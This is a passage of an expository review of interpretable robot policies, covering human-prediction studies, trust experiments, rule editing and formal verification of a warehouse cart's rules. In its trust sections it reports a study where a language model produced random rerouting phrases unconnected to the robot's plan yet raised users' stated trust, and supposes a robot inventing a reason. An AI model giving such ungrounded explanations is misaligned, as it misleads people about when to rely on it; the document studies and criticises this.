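One participant found a better approach by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the rules left it no way to get caught, the participant only had to check the time limit. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software find routes that barely obey the rules and show them to the reviewer. Siu and colleagues had proposed showing example runs next to the rules, and asking people which of several rule sets is valid instead of whether a particular one is. Neither group tested these displays. A single session may also be too short for practice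 to help, since much of the evidence for this kind of teaching comes from courses that last a semester or more.

### Predicting a single action

Working out what a robot will do next is easier when people already know its state. Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. Participants worked out each policy's action in five states. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as easier to understand and use.

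The researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic manageable, which biased this comparison in the network's favor. Participants who saw the original weights afterward said they would have abandoned the task with them. Silva and colleagues report only times and ratings, not how often the predictions were right. Their result is therefore about effort, which they measured in people, whereas Kohler and colleagues timed a processor.

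Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, measured how well people predicted a simulated car's actions. They recruited 231 people online and showed them short videos of the car on a three-lane highway. After each of four videos, participants chose the car's next actions from five options and rated their confidence. They then repeated the task with a description of the car's policy. The content was the same for everyone, but each person saw it as a decision tree, a program of if-else statements, text generated from a template, or a more readable version of that text.

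The score for each person combined correctness with confidence:

score = Σ cδ (with the description) − Σ cδ (without it)

where δ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, c is the confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and each sum runs over the four videos. Someone who was wrong with confidence 0.4 and then right with confidence 0.8 gains 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2 on that video.

The tree helped most. In the statistical model, people with the tree gained about 2.5 points more than people with the readable text, and people with the program gained about 1.4 more. With the tree, people got roughly one more prediction right out of four than with either text. People with little background in computer science were a partial exception, since the readable text helped them relatively more. Despite the tree's better results, participants rated the readable text as more useful than the tree or the program,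 and one participant who had the program called it "functionally useless".

A warehouse that asked its staff which display they liked would therefore probably choose the text, and most of the staff might then predict what the cart will do less accurately than they would with the tree.

### From one action to a whole policy

These prediction tests measure what Lipton calls simulatability. People know the state, can work out the answer quickly, and can check it by watching the robot.

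A person who approves a whole policy makes a claim about every state, including states that nobody has mentioned. Even someone who predicts single actions with 95% accuracy has only a 36% chance of predicting 20 in a row correctly, if the errors are independent (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Correct predictions elsewhere don't make up for an error in a dangerous state.

Some faults appear only over a series of actions. A reader could trace each of the cart's actions correctly, agree each time that driving slowly near people is sensible, and still not notice that the battery will run flat in a busy aisle, because they would have to imagine a whole shift to see it.

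A readable policy may help a supervisor who wants to know what the robot will do now, but falsely reassure an inspector. The inspector needs a list of dangerous situations to test the policy on, or software that searches for them.

### Trust, reliance and results

*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) defines trust calibration as matching a person's trust to what the robot can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. Because reliability varies with the situation, calibrated trust has to vary too. For example, a supervisor may be right to trust the cart in a bright aisle but wrong to do so in a dark one.

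Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, which records only what people say. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that this stated trust can differ from the trust people show in their behavior. Reliance is behavior, such as accepting a proposal, following a robot or leaving it unsupervised. Team performance is separate from both, because people can rely on a good robot and still work more slowly with it.

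Suppose a robot arm proposes 100 actions, 90 good and 10 bad, and an operator accepts or refuses each one. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Explanation | Good actions accepted | Bad actions accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 85 |
| Persuasive | 89 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90 |
| Informative | 85 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 94 |

The persuasive explanation makes the operator accept nearly everything. It would score well on a trust questionnaire, and it raises the number of correct decisions because the robot is usually right. But the operator also accepts nine of the ten bad actions. An experiment can detect this only if the robot is sometimes wrong and the researchers count those cases separately.

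### What people say after an explanation

In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Some fires took both of them to put out. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help because it was helping someone leave the building, but the player couldn't see it doing so. Half of the players got the message "I'm busy." The others read that the robot couldn't come yet because it first had to help someone evacuate. Thirty seconds later the robot was available again. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

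| Message | Just before the refusal | At the refusal | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Giving the reason did not prevent the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. Without the reason, trust recovered only about halfway, and the difference at the end was statistically significant. A longer questionnaire before and after the game gave weaker support. Scores fell by 6.4 points with "I'm busy" and by 5.8 points with the reason. These falls are nearly the same size, although Webb and colleagues stress that only the larger one was significant.

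The messages also differed in length and courtesy, which may account for part of the effect. Players could not check the reason the robot gave. It was true in this game, but a robot that had made up the evacuation would have sent the same message and presumably regained the same trust. The experiment doesn't show whether people would have relied on the robot more, because the game forced them to use it for some fires.

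In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot led 12 participants along a hallway by a harness handle. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, turned the detected obstacles into spoken phrases of about eight words. It received only the obstacles in one condition and also the planned route in a second. In a third, it received the route and more camera frames, and spoke every two seconds instead of every three.

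Participants rated the route version at the slower pace highest. Its average trust score was 3.81 out of 5, compared with 3.49 for the faster version, though this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Satisfaction with the explanations was 3.74 compared with 3.26, a difference that remained significant. The two blind or visually impaired participants didn't report the overload that sighted participants felt at the faster pace, so a design tuned to blindfolded volunteers could give blind and visually impaired users too little information.

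Trust and satisfaction with the explanations were almost perfectly correlated (0.95). This is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people filled in both questionnaires after the same walk, and the trust questionnaire included items about how well the robot communicated. Young and colleagues also had no condition without explanations, so they could compare kinds of explanation but couldn't tell whether explaining raised trust at all.

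With the route information, the robot sometimes announced a turn that didn't exist, and at least one participant noticed and was less satisfied. The robot also failed to detect walls and support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them. Still, the two participants who were blind or visually impaired both praised how definite the robot sounded, and one said that "it wasn't guessing". The language model's definite tone didn't indicate whether a statement was correct. A phrase such as "possible turn ahead" might have been less comforting but more useful to somebody who can't see the hallway.

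*Trust Through Transparency* (Sotomi, Kodi and Arab, 2025) provides the clearest case of trust without grounds. Thirty students and faculty members watched a mobile robot describe what it saw and announce a change of route. 73% agreed that the explanations helped them understand the robot's decisions, and 67% agreed that they increased their trust. But the explanations came from a language model prompted to describe the camera view and end with a "random suitable rerouting phrase". The model received an image caption and a summary of a heat map, but the prompt contained no information about the planned path. The phrase could therefore match the robot's movement only by luck or because the scene left few alternatives.

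The timing made a causal link even less likely, because explanations took about 20 seconds on average to appear after the software started, and a whole test drive took about 22 seconds. The paper's overall preference score is also wrong. A neutral answer counts as half a vote, so 22 people in favor and 6 neutral out of 30 should give 83.3%, not the reported 76.7%.

Only 30 people took part, so the 67% who reported more trust could correspond to between about 49% and 81% of a larger population, assuming the sample was random. The survey's wording may also have raised the figure, since it is easy to agree that "the robot's explanations increased my trust in it" to be polite to the researchers in the room.

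### Better understanding, slower work

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) measured understanding and team performance separately. The "robot" was a software character in the game Minecraft that fetched and crafted materials while a person built a house from 89 parts. Two four-leaf decision trees controlled it. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other selected the robot's action.

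In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play. They saw no explanation, a short status phrase with the trees' current outputs, or the trees themselves with the active branches highlighted. Every two minutes, the researchers blanked the screen and asked questions about the situation. Neither explanation affected how well people knew what was currently happening, which the video already showed. Both helped people understand how the robot made its decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next.

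In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot, once with each kind of explanation. Paleja and colleagues divided them by how fast they had built the house alone. The 13 slower builders, called novices, finished sooner with status phrases than with trees or no explanation. The 17 faster builders, called experts, took longer with explanations than without, and longer still when the screen showed both trees instead of one.

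The experts probably lost time because reading the trees distracted them from building. They already had a fair idea of what a helpful partner would do. The tree that best supported prediction in the first experiment did not help novices in the second, when they had their own work to do. This fits the earlier distinction between roles, since someone watching a robot has time to study a tree, while someone working beside it may need only a short message such as "fetching planks".

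Everyone, including the experts whom explanations slowed down, rated the robot with trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations. A subgroup of 15 who saw only the tree that chose the actions also reported more trust with the tree than without any explanation. Participants believed they were playing with three different robots, but the program was the same each time, so the higher ratings came from the display and not from any improvement in the robot.

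The extra trust may have been justified, because the robot was helpful and people may have trusted it too little when they couldn't see its reasons. To find out, the researchers would have needed to test a version that was sometimes unhelpful, with trees that showed this.

### When the robot is wrong

Overtrust is trust beyond what the robot's reliability justifies. In a 2016 demonstration by Paul Robinette and colleagues, cited by Webb and colleagues, a robot guided people to a meeting room, and then a fire alarm sounded and artificial smoke filled the hallway. All 26 participants followed the robot toward an exit, although half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. They relied on the robot in the strict sense, since they could have left the way they came in. The result shows that seeing a robot fail doesn't always reduce reliance on it, at least under time pressure.

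Explanations can help people catch errors. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which people guided a simulated car through a city. The car suggested turns, some of them wrong, and explained its suggestions with text, decision trees or maps of the most important inputs. When the software chose the type of explanation by balancing what each person liked against what helped them perform, participants identified significantly more of the wrong suggestions than when it considered only their preferences or didn't adapt to them. Along with the highway videos, this suggests that people given their favorite type of explanation may miss errors that another type would help them catch.

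Kenny and colleagues tested whether their driving concepts could correct a false belief. Online participants watched videos of the robotaxi behaving oddly in three situations, such as stopping for no visible reason. One group read the concept-based explanation. The other read that "the car learned to drive from human expert demonstrations", which is true of many cars and doesn't explain the odd behavior. Both groups then rated how much they agreed with the safety driver's original, mistaken theory on a seven-point scale. The researchers conclude that the concepts improved people's mental models.

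The control group also received an explanation, so any difference between the groups has to come from its content. This makes the design stronger than a comparison with no explanation. Sotomi and colleagues could have learned much more by giving half their participants phrases that matched the planner and half phrases that didn't. The online test still measured only belief, not whether a person in the driver's seat would take over at the right moment.

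Making people think before they accept advice may also reduce overtrust. Hurley and colleagues cite a study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing participants to engage with an AI system's advice led them to rely on it more appropriately, although they disliked the process. Approval screens for robots could require the operator to predict the next action before showing it. A warehouse would probably reserve this step for risky actions, because operators would not want to make a prediction before every routine movement.

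Overtrust can also build up slowly. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) describes a user whose confidence grows through many routine handovers while the robot's hardware wears out. It argues that this user matters most and that single-session studies can't observe this change. A robot that fails in one of every 100 handovers still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 in a row without a failure. One that drops something once in 10,000 handovers will almost certainly drop nothing during any 20-minute experiment or a user's first few weeks.

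### What small experiments can show

Most of these experiments are small. With 19 players in each group, as in the firefighting game, a comparison is likely to detect a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Smaller effects would usually be missed, though they might matter a great deal across thousands of robots. Significant results from small groups also tend to exaggerate effects, because only the larger estimates reach significance.

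The participants weren't operators either. Those in the house-building experiment were 18 to 23 years old, and the only risk they faced was finishing a house late. Tambwekar and Gombolay suspect that people watching a simulated highway may not have felt the consequences of a crash, and that this could be why the format of the explanation had no significant effect on trust. A forklift driver who has shared an aisle with the cart for a year has more at stake than these participants did, and has seen far more of how the cart behaves.

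The tendency to overlook the losing case in a set of rules probably carries over to real work, because it has appeared in more than one experiment. Siu and colleagues found signs of the same bias when they reanalyzed data from students and researchers who already knew temporal logic. Familiar surroundings may help a real inspector, but a deadline won't. The trust ratings are less likely to carry over, because they depend on the robot's appearance, the danger, the wording of the questionnaire and how long people have known the robot. A score of 7.89 out of 10 in a game is weak evidence that a firefighter would follow a robot into smoke.

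### Does readability earn trust?

Advocates of readable policies often claim that people will trust a robot they can understand, and that this trust will be justified. Some of the evidence supports this claim. Decision trees improved people's predictions in the highway and Minecraft experiments, and people who can predict a robot's behavior have a sound basis for deciding when to rely on it. The wrong-turn experiment comes closest to showing each step from a well-chosen explanation to better detection of the robot's errors.

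The opposing claim is that explanations mainly persuade. The robot with random rerouting phrases and the identical Minecraft robots that people rated differently both support it. Hurley and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by Serhiy Kandul and colleagues of experiments on explainable AI, which found that people performed very poorly even when they reported more understanding and trust. In the temporal-logic experiment, people were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

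The two claims are compatible because they concern different measurements. Readable policies can help people predict what a robot will do, and explanations of almost any quality can raise their ratings of trust. A rise in stated trust is therefore no evidence that an explanation was faithful or that anyone understood it. If a vendor reports that customers trust its robot more since it began explaining itself, this shows only that they like the explanations.

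None of these experiments compares faithful explanations with invented ones on a real robot that sometimes fails, while recording when people rely on it. That comparison would be more informative than another questionnaire. If people relied on the robot equally in both conditions, the explanations would be persuading them without helping them judge when to rely on it. If people given faithful explanations stepped in more often just before a failure than those given invented ones, and no more often otherwise, the explanations would justify their trust.

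A warehouse can run a modest version of this test during training. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends structured first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. Supervisors could predict whether the cart will stop for a dummy in bright light, in dim light and behind a shelf, then watch each trial. The engineers should include a few trials that they know the cart will fail. Supervisors who expect it to stop every time need more training, however highly they rate its explanations.

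## How operators correct a robot by changing its rules

When a robot does the wrong thing, an operator who can read its rules may be able to fix the problem by editing one of them. The edit can take seconds, but checking what else it changes takes longer. Without that check, even moving a single line can make the robot dangerous.

### From a complaint to an edit

Suppose a clerk works behind a steel rail, 2.5 m from the warehouse cart's route, and the cart crawls past the desk at 0.3 m/s all day. A correction might run as follows:

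1. A supervisor notices the slow driving and reports it.
2. An engineer checks the log and finds that rule 2 fired with the nearest person at 2.5 m.
3. The engineer measures the real distance. If the logged value were wrong, the fault would lie in the perception software, and editing the rules would only hide it.
4. The engineer changes a threshold, a condition or the order of the rules.
5. Software tests the new list on stored cases and in simulation.
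6. One cart runs the new list for a few days, and the engineer keeps the old list in case it has to come back.

It is better to make rule 2 count only people on the cart's side of the rail than to lower its threshold from 3 m to 2.4 m. The lower threshold would let the cart pass the clerk at full speed, but the cart would also get closer to everyone else before slowing down, and 2.4 m is less than the 2.97 m that the earlier braking calculation requires. To count only people on the cart's side, the perception software has to report where people are as well as how far away they are.

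If a neural network drove the cart, there would be no rule to look up. The team would record demonstrations of the cart passing the desk at normal speed, add them to the training data and retrain the network. The demonstrations wouldn't show why the clerk is an exception, so the network might learn to pass every seated person at normal speed. Retraining would also change weights that the network uses in other states, so the team would have to repeat all its tests.

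Demonstrations have an advantage over rule changes when nobody can put the correction into words. A rule can refer only to quantities in the robot's state, but a person can show a robot how to tilt a pan without being able to name the angle.

### How a small edit reaches distant states

Suppose an operator moves the battery rule to the top of the list to keep the cart's battery from running flat in a busy aisle. At 12% charge, the cart now heads for the charger even with a person 0.5 m away. The operator didn't change the stop rule, but the cart never checks it when the battery is low.

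The table compares this edit with the repair suggested earlier, which adds a rule just below the stop rule. The added rule sends a cart with a low battery to the charger at 0.3 m/s when someone is near.

| Nearest person | Battery | Original list | Battery rule at the top | Extra rule below the stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 12% | stop | go to charger | stop |
| 0.5 m | 80% | stop | stop | stop |
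| 2 m | 12% | route at 0.3 m/s | go to charger, no speed set | go to charger at 0.3 m/s |
| 2 m | 80% | route at 0.3 m/s | route at 0.3 m/s | route at 0.3 m/s |
| 5 m | 12% | go to charger | go to charger | go to charger |
| 5 m | 80% | route at 1.5 m/s | route at 1.5 m/s | route at 1.5 m/s |

The operator wanted to change only the third row. The extra rule does that, while moving the battery rule also changes the first row.

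A rule applies only when none of the rules above it does, so editing one rule can change when the rules below it apply, but not what the robot does in any state that a higher rule covers. With the stop rule locked in first place, no edit to a lower rule can make the cart keep driving when a person is measured at 0.5 m.

An edit can also do harm by changing how the cart moves. Suppose someone deletes rule 2 because the cart is too slow. The stop rule still fires at 1 m, but the cart is now travelling at 1.5 m/s at that point and needs 1.05 m to stop, so it would still be moving when it reached a person standing in its way.

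### Tests that catch bad edits

A regression test reruns old cases after a change to check that nothing else has broken. For the cart, the thresholds at 1 m, 3 m and 15% divide the possible states into the six kinds in the table. Software can run the old and new lists on one state of each kind, plus states just either side of each threshold, and show the engineer every difference. A list with three thresholds for each of ten quantities has 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million, which a computer can still check quickly.

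Replaying a week of logged states also shows how often an edit would have changed what the robot did. But the log may not include any moment when the battery was low and someone stood 0.5 m away, so the engineer has to add such cases by hand. In some of them, no edit should be allowed to change the robot's response. For example, it should always stop when a person is 0.5 m away, whatever its battery level.

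Single-state tests would show that deleting rule 2 changes the cart's speed at 2 m, but detecting that the cart then hits someone requires a simulation in which it moves, brakes and encounters people. Ringer and Tokic already rerun a policy after every automatic cut and log its reward, and a team could do the same after each human edit. A reward threshold alone isn't enough, because a rare collision might barely lower the average reward. Without a formal proof, an engineer needs both the single-state tests and the simulation.

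### Editing what a network has learned

An operator can also edit rules extracted from a neural network. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, distill networks into Python programs made of if-else statements. Each test checks one quantity, or the difference between two, against a threshold. A difference often has an everyday meaning, such as the distance between two objects, which helps anyone who wants to change the rule. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games, but the method failed on two simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Hopper. The researchers also edited programs to correct game-playing policies that had learned the wrong goal. Such an edit changes a robot's behavior only if the program controls the robot in place of the network.

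Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, instead build a network that people can convert into logic and back. Its inputs run from −1 (false) to 1 (true). They pass through a layer of "and" nodes and then a layer of "or" nodes, one for each action. Each node computes

y = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), with β = δ (max |wᵢ| − Σ |wᵢ|)

where the xᵢ are its inputs, the wᵢ are learned weights, and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. Setting δ to 1 makes an "and" node. With two inputs of weight 6, β is 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the sum is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6 and the output is almost exactly 1. If one is false, the sum is −6 and the output is almost −1. Setting δ to −1 makes β equal to 6, so one true input is enough, which is an "or".

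Training starts with δ, which sets how strict the network's logic is, near 0.1 and raises it gradually, because the network may fail to learn if the logic is strict at the start. Afterward, software removes connections that don't affect behavior and rounds every remaining weight to −6, 0 or 6. A weight of 6 becomes a condition in a rule, −6 becomes "not" that condition, and 0 leaves the condition out. For deterministic policies, operators can also translate an edited rule back into the network, which runs much faster than the logic program.

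Baugh and colleagues tested this in simple corridors, blackjack, a taxi task and a corridor with three doors. In the door task, an agent sees a 3 × 3 patch of the grid ahead and can turn, move forward or "toggle" a door. In 25 of 32 training runs, the result was a logic program that finished the corridor in the fewest possible steps. One of these programs toggles if a closed door is directly ahead, and moves forward if a wall is in the top right corner of its view. Anyone reading the second rule can see that it suits this corridor and might fail in another.

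The researchers then changed the task so that the agent had to toggle the goal from the square in front of it instead of moving onto it. An ordinary network trained on the first task failed. They added a toggle rule, put an extra condition on the "forward" rule and converted the program back, and the edited policy solved the new task without retraining. A similar edit worked when the agent had to stand on the goal and toggle. The extra condition was presumably necessary because the rules have no order, so nothing determines which one applies when two fire at once. An editor who adds a rule may therefore have to narrow an old one.

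Rounding the weights can damage a policy before anybody edits it. In one failed run, three conditions for an action had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. After rounding, they all counted equally, so the weakest could trigger the action without the other two, at the same time as the correct action. In blackjack, the win rate fell from 42.2% to 40.8% after conversion to rules. An engineer should therefore test the extracted rules before editing them, to avoid blaming an edit for an earlier fault.

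### Writing and correcting policies in ordinary language

Many operators would rather describe a correction than edit code. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to turn a description of a policy into a decision tree, in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*. Online workers filled in a blank tree of up to 15 fields with conditions and actions from a fixed set, then described the same policy in their own words. The researchers collected 200 pairs of trees and descriptions for a taxi task and 200 for highway driving, and added paraphrased copies.

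For 87% of taxi descriptions and 81% of highway descriptions, the network exactly reproduced the tree the writer had filled in. The writers had just completed their trees, so their sentences probably followed the tree's structure more closely than an operator's complaint would.

The tree then serves as a starting point for reinforcement learning. In both tasks, the best tree built from language began with a higher reward than a randomly initialized tree and reached a higher maximum. But the researchers picked that tree from 15 to 25 candidates, which makes the result look better than it would for a typical candidate. Training can also change the tree so that it no longer does what the operator asked, so the operator needs to read the final tree as well as the first one.

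Language models allow a looser division of labor. In *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans* (Zhu, 2026), a language model turns instructions into a small program with named quantities, such as "target speed", and demonstrations set the numbers. Told to "slow down near people", the model might write a formula that lowers the cart's speed as distance shrinks, with an unknown factor θ. Training then chooses θ to minimize

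Σ (a − π(s))²

where a is the person's action in state s and π(s) is the program's.

For a simulated lunar lander, a program with 15 adjustable numbers succeeded at least 7 percentage points more often than a neural network with 25 times as many, given the same demonstrations. When Zhu replaced the language model's initial values with random ones, the success rate fell from 89% to 70%.

Zhu also tested the method with 34 people, most with little or no experience developing AI. They taught a simulated race car using a game controller. Half could only demonstrate, and their data trained an ordinary neural network. The others could also give instructions, read a summary of the resulting strategy and revise their instructions.

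Both groups reached about the same speed on the training track. The group with instructions used 44% less demonstration data. It took 36 minutes on average, compared with 28 for the other group, but that difference was not statistically significant. The average speed of cars from the group with instructions was about 8 points higher on new tracks and 11 points higher when Zhu added noise to the controls, on a scale where both groups scored around 50 in normal driving.

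The summaries helped some people make precise corrections. One summary mentioned a quantity called "border" that marked sharp corners. The participant who read it then told the car to accelerate when "border" was below 0.4, and the next program contained exactly that test.

But when an operator adds an instruction, the language model rewrites the whole program from the full set of instructions and training refits all its numbers, so a sentence about corners could change how the car drives on straight roads. Instructions also can't override demonstrations. If someone says "go fast" while driving slowly, the program learns that slow speed as "fast". An operator who wants a cart to be more careful than its demonstrations would have to record new ones.

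Software can also edit the rules. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues have a language model write a policy tree, try it with a partner in a cooking game and revise the branches that caused problems. With human partners, the full method scored higher on average than two simplified versions in all five kitchens. A person could review each revision, but these scores don't show whether reviewers would catch a bad one.

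### When people edit their teammate

The most direct test of rule editing is in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024). Fifty people played the cooking game Overcooked, ten with each of five kinds of software teammate. Each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens.

| Teammate | What happened between rounds |
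|---|---|
| Editable tree | The person saw the tree and could change its tests, actions and probabilities |
| Self-updating tree | Software retrained the tree for five minutes, using the person's recent play, and showed the result |
| Visible fixed tree | The person saw the tree |
| Hidden fixed tree | The person saw nothing |
| Neural network | The person saw nothing |

The starting trees had only two or three leaves, and editors could expand them to 16. The trees were also weaker than the network from the start. With simulated partners, they scored 315 to the network's 403 in a kitchen where a barrier forced the players to cooperate, and 171 to the network's 295 in one where cooperation was optional.

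With human partners in the first kitchen, the neural network's teams did significantly better than all the others, and no group improved significantly over the four rounds. However, some editors beat the best score of any network team in the last two rounds.

In the second kitchen, teams with an editable tree improved over the rounds, and their best-round scores were significantly higher than those of teams with any other kind of tree. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of teams with a network, but with ten people per group the study could have missed a sizable difference. Teams that could see the fixed tree did not do measurably better than teams that could not, so being able to change the tree probably mattered more than being able to read it.

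No group came close to 408, the score of two simple hand-written programs that shared ingredients in that kitchen. The study supports letting people edit a weak tree, but it doesn't show that an edited tree is better than a good neural network or a well-designed program. Because the trees started so far behind, it also can't show how editing would compare with a network that started at the same quality.

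Editing suited some people much better than others. Those who already knew decision trees improved more in the second kitchen. Ratings of the editing interface averaged 58 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 28. Paleja and colleagues suggest checking edits for logical inconsistencies and simulating them before the next round. In the game, a bad edit only lost players points, so they could safely discover it by playing.

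### Who may edit, and when to stop the robot

A warehouse can't let staff discover bad edits that way. The people who notice a problem also may not be best placed to change the rules. A floor supervisor knows which aisles are busy but may not know that the 3 m limit comes from a braking calculation. One sensible division is to let supervisors choose among tested settings, such as a slower route speed for a crowded aisle, and let trained engineers change the rules' conditions and order. A second engineer should approve any change to the rules about people, subject to legal requirements. Staff should not be able to change the speed and force limits in an outer safety layer from the ordinary editing screen.

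Even a setting that looks cautious needs testing. Raising the stop distance from 1 m to 4 m could leave the cart stopped in a narrow aisle for as long as anyone is working there, perhaps in front of a fire exit.

When somebody is in danger, the operator should stop the robot instead of editing its rules. A cart moving at 1.5 m/s covers 90 m in the minute it might take to open the editor and change a number. The stop button has to work independently of the rule list, so that a bad edit can't disable it. Robots that could fall or drop a load need to move into a tested safe posture when stopped, instead of just losing power.

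The robot should also stay stopped if the logged distances are wrong, if nobody can explain the action, or if there is no time to run the tests. A supervisor under pressure to clear a blocked aisle is likely to choose the edit that gets the cart moving, and its effect on a person at 0.5 m may not show until days later. Restoring the last tested rule list is usually safer than writing a new one during a shift, unless the old list caused the problem.

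## Checking rules before use and investigating accidents afterward

Engineers can check a policy by reading it, testing it, and formally verifying it, which means proving by computation that the policy satisfies a stated property in every state covered. Each check is stronger than the one before but takes more work. If an accident happens, readable rules can also help investigators, provided the robot recorded which rule it was following and what it had sensed.

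### Reading for gaps and conflicts

A gap is a state in which no rule applies, and a conflict is one in which two rules require different actions. In an ordered list, the reader has to work out when each rule applies, given the rules above it. For the warehouse cart, let d be the measured distance in meters to the nearest person and b the battery charge in percent.

| Rule | Applies when | Action |
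|---|---|---|
| 1 | d < 1 | stop |
| 2 | 1 ≤ d < 3 | drive at 0.3 m/s |
| 3 | d ≥ 3 and b < 15 | go to the charger |
| 4 | d ≥ 3 and b ≥ 15 | follow the route at 1.5 m/s |

Every pair of numbers fits exactly one row, so the list has no gaps or conflicts. We can also use the table to prove that the robot always stops when it measures a person within 1 m. If d is below 1, rule 1 applies whatever the battery charge. Rule 2 requires d to be at least 1, and rules 3 and 4 require it to be at least 3, so stopping is the only possible action. This argument covers infinitely many states, including ones nobody would have thought to test.

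It does assume that d is a number. If the sensor fails and returns no value, many programming languages treat both "d < 1" and "d < 3" as false. The cart then follows rule 3 or rule 4, and with a charged battery it drives at full speed with no information about where people are. The word "otherwise" made the rules cover every case, but it did so by assigning unknown states to the riskiest action. Adding a new first rule that stops the cart when it has no valid distance would fix this.

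The proof concerns a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, such as a cart with a low battery reaching the charger. The cart's list doesn't guarantee this, because rule 3 never applies while somebody is within 3 m. The extra rule suggested earlier removes most of the problem, but a person who stands 0.9 m away all day still keeps the cart from moving. No safe rule can prevent that, so proving that the cart recharges requires assuming that people eventually step aside.

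### Testing for rare failures

Reading the rules shows what a robot will decide, but not how it will then move. Simulation can include brakes, delays and moving people, but it covers only the cases that someone runs. If a cart completes n independent simulated trips without a collision, its collision rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 trips without a collision, the rate could still be one in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million such trips.

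*Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) reduces this number by sampling failures directly instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. The method generates combinations of sensor noise and disturbances that make the robot fail, and calculates the overall probability of failure. It works even when the simulator is a black box. But the engineer has to supply the probability of each kind of noise and disturbance, and if people step out from behind shelves more often than the engineer assumes, the calculated failure rate will be too low.

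### How a solver checks the rules and the motion together

A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, or proves that there are none. To check that the cart never touches a person while it is moving, an engineer gives the solver four things:

1. The policy, as formulas such as "if d < 1, the commanded speed is 0".
2. A model of the motion. If v is the cart's speed and p is the speed of a person walking toward it, the distance after a tenth of a second is d − 0.1(v + p). The cart takes 0.2 s to react and then slows by 0.15 m/s in each step.
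3. The starting states. Here the cart is moving at up to 1.5 m/s, the nearest person is at least 3 m away, and p is at most 1.6 m/s.
4. The opposite of the property: at some step, d is 0 or less while v is above 0.

Any values that satisfy all four describe a collision. If there are none, the property holds for every starting state and walking speed in the model.

With the cart's present rules, the solver would find a collision. A person walks toward the cart at 1.6 m/s, and the cart measures a distance of exactly 3 m. Rule 2 applies only below 3 m, so the cart drives on at 1.5 m/s. At the next reading the person is 2.69 m away. The braking calculation for the outer safety layer showed that the cart needs 2.97 m to stop in time, so it is still rolling at roughly 0.25 m/s when it touches the person. If the engineer raises the threshold in rule 2 to 4 m and limits the check to people who start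 at least 4 m away, the solver finds no collision.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees (2023)* describes two ways for a solver to handle many steps. The first writes all the steps as one formula, with a copy of the policy for each step, and this formula can become too big to solve. The second calculates the set of states that the robot could reach after a few steps, encloses it in a simple shape such as a rectangle, and repeats the calculation starting from that shape.

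### Proofs about decision trees, from 2018 to 2026

VIPER, the method for distilling networks into trees, came with some early proofs of this kind. Bastani and colleagues examined the losing start that the solver had found in simplified Pong and identified a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They repaired the tree by adding a test at the top to override that action. With either this repair or a slightly longer paddle, the solver proved that the tree never loses.

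Bastani and colleagues proved that, in a game of any length, a ball starting in the upper half of the screen keeps returning there. They only had to show that it always returns within 40 steps, because it is then back among the starting states and the same proof applies again. Each check took under five seconds. For a cart balancing a pole, they had no such return to the starting states, and proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of the motion.

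They also measured how far a state can change before the policy picks a different action. This took under three seconds per state for a Pong tree with 769 nodes. For a neural network, a verification tool of the time took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on a fifth. The comparison helps explain why trees looked attractive in 2018, but it doesn't show how large the gap is now, because the two policies were trained separately and verification tools may have improved in the eight years since.

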